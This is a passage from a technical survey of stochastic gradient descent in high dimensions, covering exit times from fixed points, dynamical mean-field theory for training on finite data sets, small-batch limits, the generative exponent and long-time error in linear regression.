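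A more promising route is to apply Katzenberger's theorem to the summary statistics, which settle close to a set of fixed points. The original theorem does not require the drift to be a gradient, so the corrector does not rule this out in principle. However, one would need to know the drift of the statistics to an accuracy better than 1/d, and asymptotic closability guarantees only that the errors vanish, not how fast. The set of fixed points must also attract SGD from all sides, which the quarter-circle does not do at its ends. There appears to be no published theorem that applies this approach for growing d.

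### Rare jumps out of stable fixed points

An isolated stable fixed point pulls SGD back after every ordinary fluctuation. To leave, SGD needs a long run of unusual examples that all push the same way. Consider one statistic that obeys

du = h(u) dt + √(c/d) s(u) dB

where s(u) is now the strength of the noise. The probability that the solution follows a given path is roughly

exp(−(d/2c) ∫ (u′ − h)²/s² dt)

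because the Brownian motion has to supply the difference between the path's velocity u′ and the drift. The cheapest way to climb from a fixed point to a barrier is to follow the drift backwards, with u′ = −h. The expected waiting time is then about e^(dV), where

V = (2/c) ∫ |h|/s² du

and the integral runs from the fixed point to the barrier. The exponent is proportional to d, so the time is exponential in the dimension.

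Linear regression has only one fixed point, but for small c we can still estimate how long R takes to reach twice its noise floor. Here h = −2R + cσ² and s² = 4Rσ², so V = ½(1 − log 2) ≈ 0.153. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the waiting time is 5 million units of t at d = 100 and about 10^66 at d = 1,000. For most purposes, such events never happen in high dimension unless the fixed point is close to the threshold at which it disappears, where V is small.

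The exponential estimate assumes that the noise behaves like Brownian motion even in extreme events, which can be false. In phase retrieval, a single step adds (c²/d)g² to the squared length of w, where g is cubic in Gaussian variables. If these variables are of size d^(1/6) for one example, the length changes by order one, and this happens with probability about e^(−Kd^(1/3)) for some constant K. With label noise and a small enough c, SGD can settle near v, and one such example can push it into the region where the weights blow up. The waiting time is then at most exponential in d^(1/3), which is far shorter than e^(dV) for large d.

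### Exit times in fixed dimension

The integral above comes from Freidlin and Wentzell's large-deviation theory, which several papers have applied to SGD with a fixed number of weights. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) computes mean exit times for a continuous-time model. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) proves a large-deviation principle for the paths of SGD itself and uses it to find where SGD spends most of its time.

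Such results give little information when d grows. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) bounds the mean exit time from a neighbourhood of a minimum, even for degenerate noise. For a ball of radius ρ centred at the minimum, starting from the centre, the lower bound is ρ²/(ησ_max d) for batches of one example, where σ_max bounds the noise variance in any direction. With η = c/d this is ρ²/(cσ_max), which does not grow with d. The upper bound is exponential in 1/η, and so in d, and the true exit time could lie anywhere between the two. The lower bound can be of the right order in d, since in weight space SGD does leave a ball smaller than its noise floor after a time of order one. The upper bound requires noise of at least a fixed strength in one direction throughout the region, so it does not cover a perfect solution, where the noise vanishes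 and SGD stays permanently.

How long SGD stays in a basin depends on the tails of the noise as much as on its variance. In *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025) prove that in one dimension, assuming only that the noise has finite variance, SGD with step size η converges to the minimum of its starting basin if the number of steps is much larger than 1/η and much smaller than 1/η². For η = c/d this would be the range between d and d². If the noise has power-law tails with index ν > 1, a single large jump can carry SGD out of the basin after about η^(−ν) steps. In *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, Wang and Rhee (2025) show that if updates are clipped at a maximum length and leaving a basin takes at least J clipped jumps, escape takes on the order of η^(−J(ν−1)−1) steps, so SGD spends almost all its time in the widest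 basins.

*Large deviations rates for stochastic gradient descent with strongly convex functions* (Bajovic, Jakovetic and Kar, 2022) proves that when the step size falls in proportion to 1/n, the probability of being outside a fixed neighbourhood of the minimum decays exponentially in n. The proof assumes noise with lighter tails than the noise in regression on Gaussian inputs. On a loss with several minima, lowering the step size too early traps SGD in the wrong one. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) analyses a step size that decreases in stages, so that SGD can cross barriers while the noise is still large. This can be exponentially faster than keeping the step size fixed.

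These exit-time theorems appear to have no counterpart for summary statistics in growing dimension, so the estimate e^(dV) remains a heuristic. Proving one looks easier than analysing the slow drift, at least for projective models with Gaussian inputs. In these models, the overlaps after one step depend only on the current overlaps, any second-layer weights and fresh random numbers. The overlaps and any such weights therefore form a Markov process with a fixed number of coordinates and steps of order 1/d, which is close to the classical setting of Freidlin and Wentzell. The proof would need to control the exponential moments of a step as well as its mean and variance. Logistic regression should meet this condition because its gradient factor is bounded, but phase retrieval does not.

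## Training on a finite data set

Online SGD needs a fresh example for every step, so a slow drift that lasts d² steps would use 100 million examples at d = 10,000. In practice, SGD draws repeatedly from a data set of fixed size n, so its weights already depend on the next example it uses. Below, n and d grow together with a fixed ratio γ = n/d.

### A second visit to the same example

In linear regression without label noise, the error on an example x is r = e·x, where e = w − v. With step size δ = c/d, one step on x multiplies this error by 1 − δ‖x‖², which is close to 1 − c. At c = 1, one step therefore fits the example almost exactly, while the prediction on an unrelated example changes only by order 1/√d.

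Steps on other examples gradually erase this effect. On average, each one multiplies e by 1 − δ, so after sd further steps a fraction e^(−cs) of the change remains. The error on x is then

Z − c e^(−cs) r

where Z is the error that SGD would make if it had skipped x. Z behaves like the error on a new example, whose mean square is R = ‖e‖². The second term is the memory of the first visit.

Because of this memory, the overlaps no longer determine their own rates of change, so their equations are not closed. Suppose that SGD makes one pass over n = d examples with c = 1. Z is correlated with r because e changes only gradually. With this correlation included, the mean squared error on an example visited sd steps before the end is R(1 − exp(−s)). Its average over the whole pass is exp(−1)R, or about 0.37R. If SGD then draws an example at random from the same set, the step changes R by −r²/d,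 so R falls at only 37% of the online rate. A weight vector with the same overlap m and squared length q, but chosen independently of the data, would improve at the full rate.

Adding the training error to the summary statistics does not close the equations. In linear regression, it leads to the same endless chain of equations as correlated inputs, with the covariance matrix of the n examples in place of C. One can still solve that chain eigenvalue by eigenvalue, but nonlinear models need a different description.

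### One typical weight and one typical example

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) comes from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with random interactions. It replaces the list of overlaps with two random processes. One, a(t), is a typical coordinate of the weight vector, multiplied by √d. The other, p(t), is the value of w·x on a typical training example. For gradient flow on the average training loss they obey

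da/dt = −Γ(t)a(t) − ∫₀ᵗ K(t, s)a(s) ds − K*(t)a* + U(t)

p(t) = Z(t) − (1/γ) ∫₀ᵗ H(t, s)ℓ(s) ds

Here a* is the matching coordinate of v, also multiplied by √d, and ℓ(s) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction at time s. In linear regression with the squared loss, ℓ(s) = p(s) − y.

The second equation is a continuous version of the formula for a second visit. Every past error on the example has changed the weights, and the memory kernel H(t, s) is the fraction of a small change to a weight at time s that remains at time t. During the single pass above, H was e^(−(t−s)) in rescaled time.

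The memory in the first equation arises because changing one weight changes the predictions on all n examples, and the errors on those examples affect later updates to that weight. The kernel K(t, s) is the average response of ℓ(t) to a small change in Z at time s. Γ and K* are the average responses of ℓ(t) to the current prediction and to v·x.

U and Z are Gaussian. U adds up many small pushes from individual examples, and because the same examples act throughout training, its values at different times are correlated. Their covariances are

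E[U(t)U(s)] = E[ℓ(t)ℓ(s)]/γ and E[Z(t)Z(s)] = E[a(t)a(s)]

At equal times, E[a²] is the squared length q, and E[a·a*] is the overlap m. DMFT therefore includes the earlier summary statistics, but it also requires correlations between different times.

The noise and the kernels depend on the distributions of a and p, which depend on the noise and the kernels. To solve the system, one guesses the covariances and kernels, simulates many copies of a and p, recomputes the averages and repeats until nothing changes. The amount of computation does not depend on d, but each kernel is a function of two times and has to be stored as a table. With Fan and Wang's time step of 0.05 epochs (an epoch is the number of steps needed to process n examples), four epochs require tables of about 80 × 80 entries. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues consider the complexity of the equations the main drawback of DMFT.

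### Proofs for gradient flow and for large batches

Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, proved that the equations for gradient flow have a unique solution and describe training on a fixed data set. They assumed that the inputs have independent coordinates with tails no heavier than Gaussian. As n and d grow, the distribution of the paths of the d weights up to any fixed time T converges in probability to the law of a, and the distribution of the n prediction paths converges to the law of p. Gradient descent has the same limit if its step size in rescaled time tends to zero. The function ℓ must be Lipschitz with Lipschitz derivatives, which excludes phase retrieval with the squared loss.

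The proof divides time into short steps and rewrites each step as part of an approximate message passing algorithm, a type of iteration whose high-dimensional limit was already known. The hard part is showing that the limit still holds as the steps shrink to zero.

Gradient flow uses the whole data set at every moment, so it has no sampling noise. Physicists had already derived DMFT equations for SGD with batches, starting with *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020), but without a full proof. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues, 2022) proved them. At each step, every example enters the batch independently with a fixed probability b, so a batch contains about bn examples. Each example in the batch moves the weights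 by order 1/d times its gradient. Together they change the overlaps by order one in a single step, so time stays discrete in the limit. After any fixed number of steps, averages over the coordinates and over the examples converge in probability to the DMFT values. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, which may be correlated, and also covers momentum.

In the proof, the earlier predictions Xw, where X is the matrix of all inputs, determine X only along a few directions. Given those predictions, the rest of X is as random as a new Gaussian matrix. The determined part produces the memory terms, and the rest produces the Gaussian noise. If SGD receives a new matrix at every step, the memory terms disappear and each coordinate follows a one-step recursion. Gerbelot and colleagues test this fresh-data case with only n = 50 and d = 100, and a single run matches the prediction almost perfectly. They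 also provide a numerical solver for reused data.

### Small batches

In practice, batches are usually a tiny fraction of the data set. In January 2026, Fan and Wang proved a limit for batches of size B = 1, or of any size that grows like n^α with α < 1. The learning rate grows in proportion to B, so each example in a batch still contributes c/d times its gradient. The limit depends on c but not on B. In their simulations, batches of size 1 and n^(1/3) give nearly the same curves.

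An epoch now takes n/B steps, a number that tends to infinity, so time becomes continuous. But SGD visits any single example only a few times, at random moments, and the equation for its prediction becomes

p(t) = Z(t) − c Σ H(t, s)ℓ(s), summed over the visits s before t

where ℓ(s) is the value just before the visit. The visits form a Poisson process with an average of one per epoch. After the first epoch, SGD has not yet used 37% of the examples and has used 26% of them at least twice.

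For any fixed number of epochs, the distributions of the weights and of the predictions at any finite set of times converge with probability one. These limits give the overlaps and the training loss, and also the test loss when the inputs are Gaussian. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It requires inputs with independent coordinates and a function ℓ with bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers linear regression but not phase retrieval.

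In February 2026, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, derived the limit of an approximation to SGD. Stochastic gradient flow is a stochastic differential equation whose increments have nearly the same mean and covariance as SGD steps:

dw = −(1/n) Σ x_i ℓ_i (dt + √(cγ) dB_i)

Every example has its own Brownian motion B_i. In the DMFT equations, this amounts to replacing the random visits by Brownian motion with the same mean and variance. The batch size may be anything of smaller order than n, as long as the ratio of learning rate to batch size stays fixed. The weights and predictions converge in probability at every fixed time in linear regression, but for nonlinear models only up to some time T*, for which the paper gives a rough lower bound proportional to (γ/c)². This restriction probably comes from the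 proof, since Fan and Wang treat the same equation over any fixed number of epochs. (Nishiyama and Imaizumi describe Fan and Wang's theorem as limited to bounded ℓ, but its stated conditions allow linear growth.)

Nishiyama and Imaizumi test their equations on SGD itself, using logistic regression with d = 1,024, n = 2,048 and batches of ten. At several learning rates, the predicted training and test errors agree well with averages over ten runs. Their theorem doesn't cover this example, because the labels are signs, which are not a smooth function of the input.

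The error from replacing SGD with the stochastic flow depends on the model. In linear regression the DMFT equations are linear, so only the mean and variance of the visits affect the overlaps and losses, and the two methods agree. In nonlinear models they can differ. Fan and Wang show this by running both methods for four epochs with n = 8,000, d = 10,000 and c = 3, then continuing with noiseless gradient flow. With a tanh activation, the difference between the methods disappears during the gradient flow. With a sine activation it persists, and SGD ends with a larger overlap and a smaller norm, apparently because the two methods have reached different kinds of minima. DMFT predicts the difference for both activations.

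### Recovering the online equations

If n is much larger than d, SGD rarely meets the same example twice in a number of steps proportional to d. Over τd steps with B = 1, the average number of visits to a given example is τ/γ. As γ tends to infinity, the sum over past visits vanishes, so p = Z is Gaussian, and the kernel K vanishes too. The noise in the weights is now uncorrelated over time, because each push comes from a different example. In rescaled time, what remains is

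da = −(Γa + K*a*) dt + √(cG) dB

where G = E[ℓ²]. Multiplying by a* and averaging gives an equation for m. Applying Itô's formula to a² gives

dq/dt = −2Γq − 2K*m + cG

For Gaussian predictions, Γq + K*m equals E[ℓ·(w·x)], so this is the online equation for the squared length, including its heating term cG. Fan and Wang check the transition with d = 4,000 and γ between 0.5 and 20. The overlap curves approach the one-pass curve as γ grows.

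This limit fixes the number of steps divided by d. Over a fixed number of epochs, reuse continues to matter however large γ is.

### The generative exponent

Reusing data can also help SGD escape from a random start. When the information exponent is 2 or more, the online equations keep the overlap at zero for any fixed multiple of d steps. With the squared loss and a student function g, the gradient factor on a first visit is

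ℓ(p, y) = (g(p) − y)g′(p)

The gradient factor ℓ(p, y) is linear in the label y, so at zero overlap only the average E[(v·x)y] can move SGD toward the hidden direction, and that average is zero here. When SGD revisits the same sample soon afterwards, the prediction has shifted to p − cℓ(p, y), which already contains y. The new gradient factor can therefore contain y², y³ and higher powers, and averages such as E[(v·x)y³] can move the overlap.

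The generative exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the conditional average E[h_k(v·x) | y] is not identically zero, where h_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial. Equivalently, it is the lowest information exponent one can get by applying a function to the labels, so it never exceeds the information exponent.

For y = z³ − 3z with z = v·x, the information exponent is 3, and online SGD needs on the order of d² examples. Cubing the labels would reduce the exponent to 1, because E[z·y³] = 324 is nonzero, so the generative exponent is 1. In phase retrieval, transforming the labels does not lower the exponent. The labels z² do not depend on the sign of z, so E[z | y] is always zero and the generative exponent is 2, the same as the information exponent.

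Fan and Wang show from their equations that if the generative exponent is 1, multi-pass SGD with a suitable student function reaches a non-zero overlap within any small fixed fraction of an epoch. The number of samples can be any fixed multiple of d. When the information exponent is 2 or more, the overlap at first grows like t², because only a fraction of order t of the steps in a short time t revisit a sample. Most student functions work, in that the polynomials that fail form a set of measure zero. The argument requires functions with bounded derivatives, so the cubic above would have to be replaced by such a function with the same exponents. The argument also doesn't determine the sign of the overlap or show that the overlap comes close to 1. Fan and Wang note that earlier work had found the same advantage for particular variants and initializations of multi-pass SGD and gradient descent.

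### Many epochs

Fan and Wang leave the long-time behaviour of their limit open. They ask, among other things, whether SGD reaches zero training loss when the number of weight vectors is fixed but much larger than n/d, so that the model has far more weights than examples. They also ask what test error it achieves after many epochs. Results for linear regression and convex losses give partial answers.

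For linear regression, Nishiyama and Imaizumi reduce DMFT to the Volterra equation that Paquette and colleagues had derived for multi-pass SGD by another route. Its solution settles for every c below 2, the same stability limit as for online SGD. For γ > 1 and label noise of variance σ², letting t tend to infinity gives

R = σ²[1/(γ − 1) + (c/(2 − c))(1 − 1/γ)]

The first term is the error of ordinary least squares on the same n examples. The second is the noise floor of online SGD multiplied by 1 − 1/γ, a factor below 1 because the weights already fit part of the label noise.

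| n/d | R/σ² at c = 1 | R/σ² at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1.003 | 0.10 |
| infinite (online) | 1 | 0.053 |

At c = 1 and n = 20d, reusing data adds almost nothing to the error because gradient noise dominates it. At c = 0.1, reuse doubles the error, so lowering the learning rate much further would help little without more data. Near γ = 1, long training can be worse than no training. At γ = 1.1, the first term alone is 10σ², whereas the zero vector has R = 1.

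When n is smaller than d, the training error tends to zero, so the gradient noise does too. Starting from w = 0, SGD converges to the same value as gradient flow, R = 1 − γ + σ²γ/(1 − γ), for every c below 2. These values apply at times that are large but fixed as d grows.

For other losses, Celentano and colleagues study the long-time limit of gradient flow. If the DMFT solution converges exponentially fast, its limit satisfies a finite set of equations that don't involve time. If the loss is also convex, then under mild further conditions these equations describe the minimizer of the training loss. Exponential convergence holds if the loss is strongly convex in the prediction and n > d, or if the loss is convex and training includes a ridge penalty, as in logistic regression with a ridge penalty. It is an open problem when exponential convergence holds more generally, and statistical physicists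 predict other kinds of long-time behaviour in non-convex problems. None of these results include the sampling noise of SGD.

Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with independent Brownian noise of constant strength added to every weight. *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions* (2025) extends DMFT to such processes, and Celentano and colleagues report that this line of work helped to prove the consistency of a method for Bayesian linear regression. For fixed n and d, the long-time distribution of Langevin dynamics has a density proportional to e^(−loss/temperature), if this can be normalized. SGD has no such general formula, because its noise depends on the current errors and disappears when the model fits every example. Even for Langevin dynamics, the formula does not give the time needed to approach that distribution, and in non-convex problems this time can grow exponentially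 with d.
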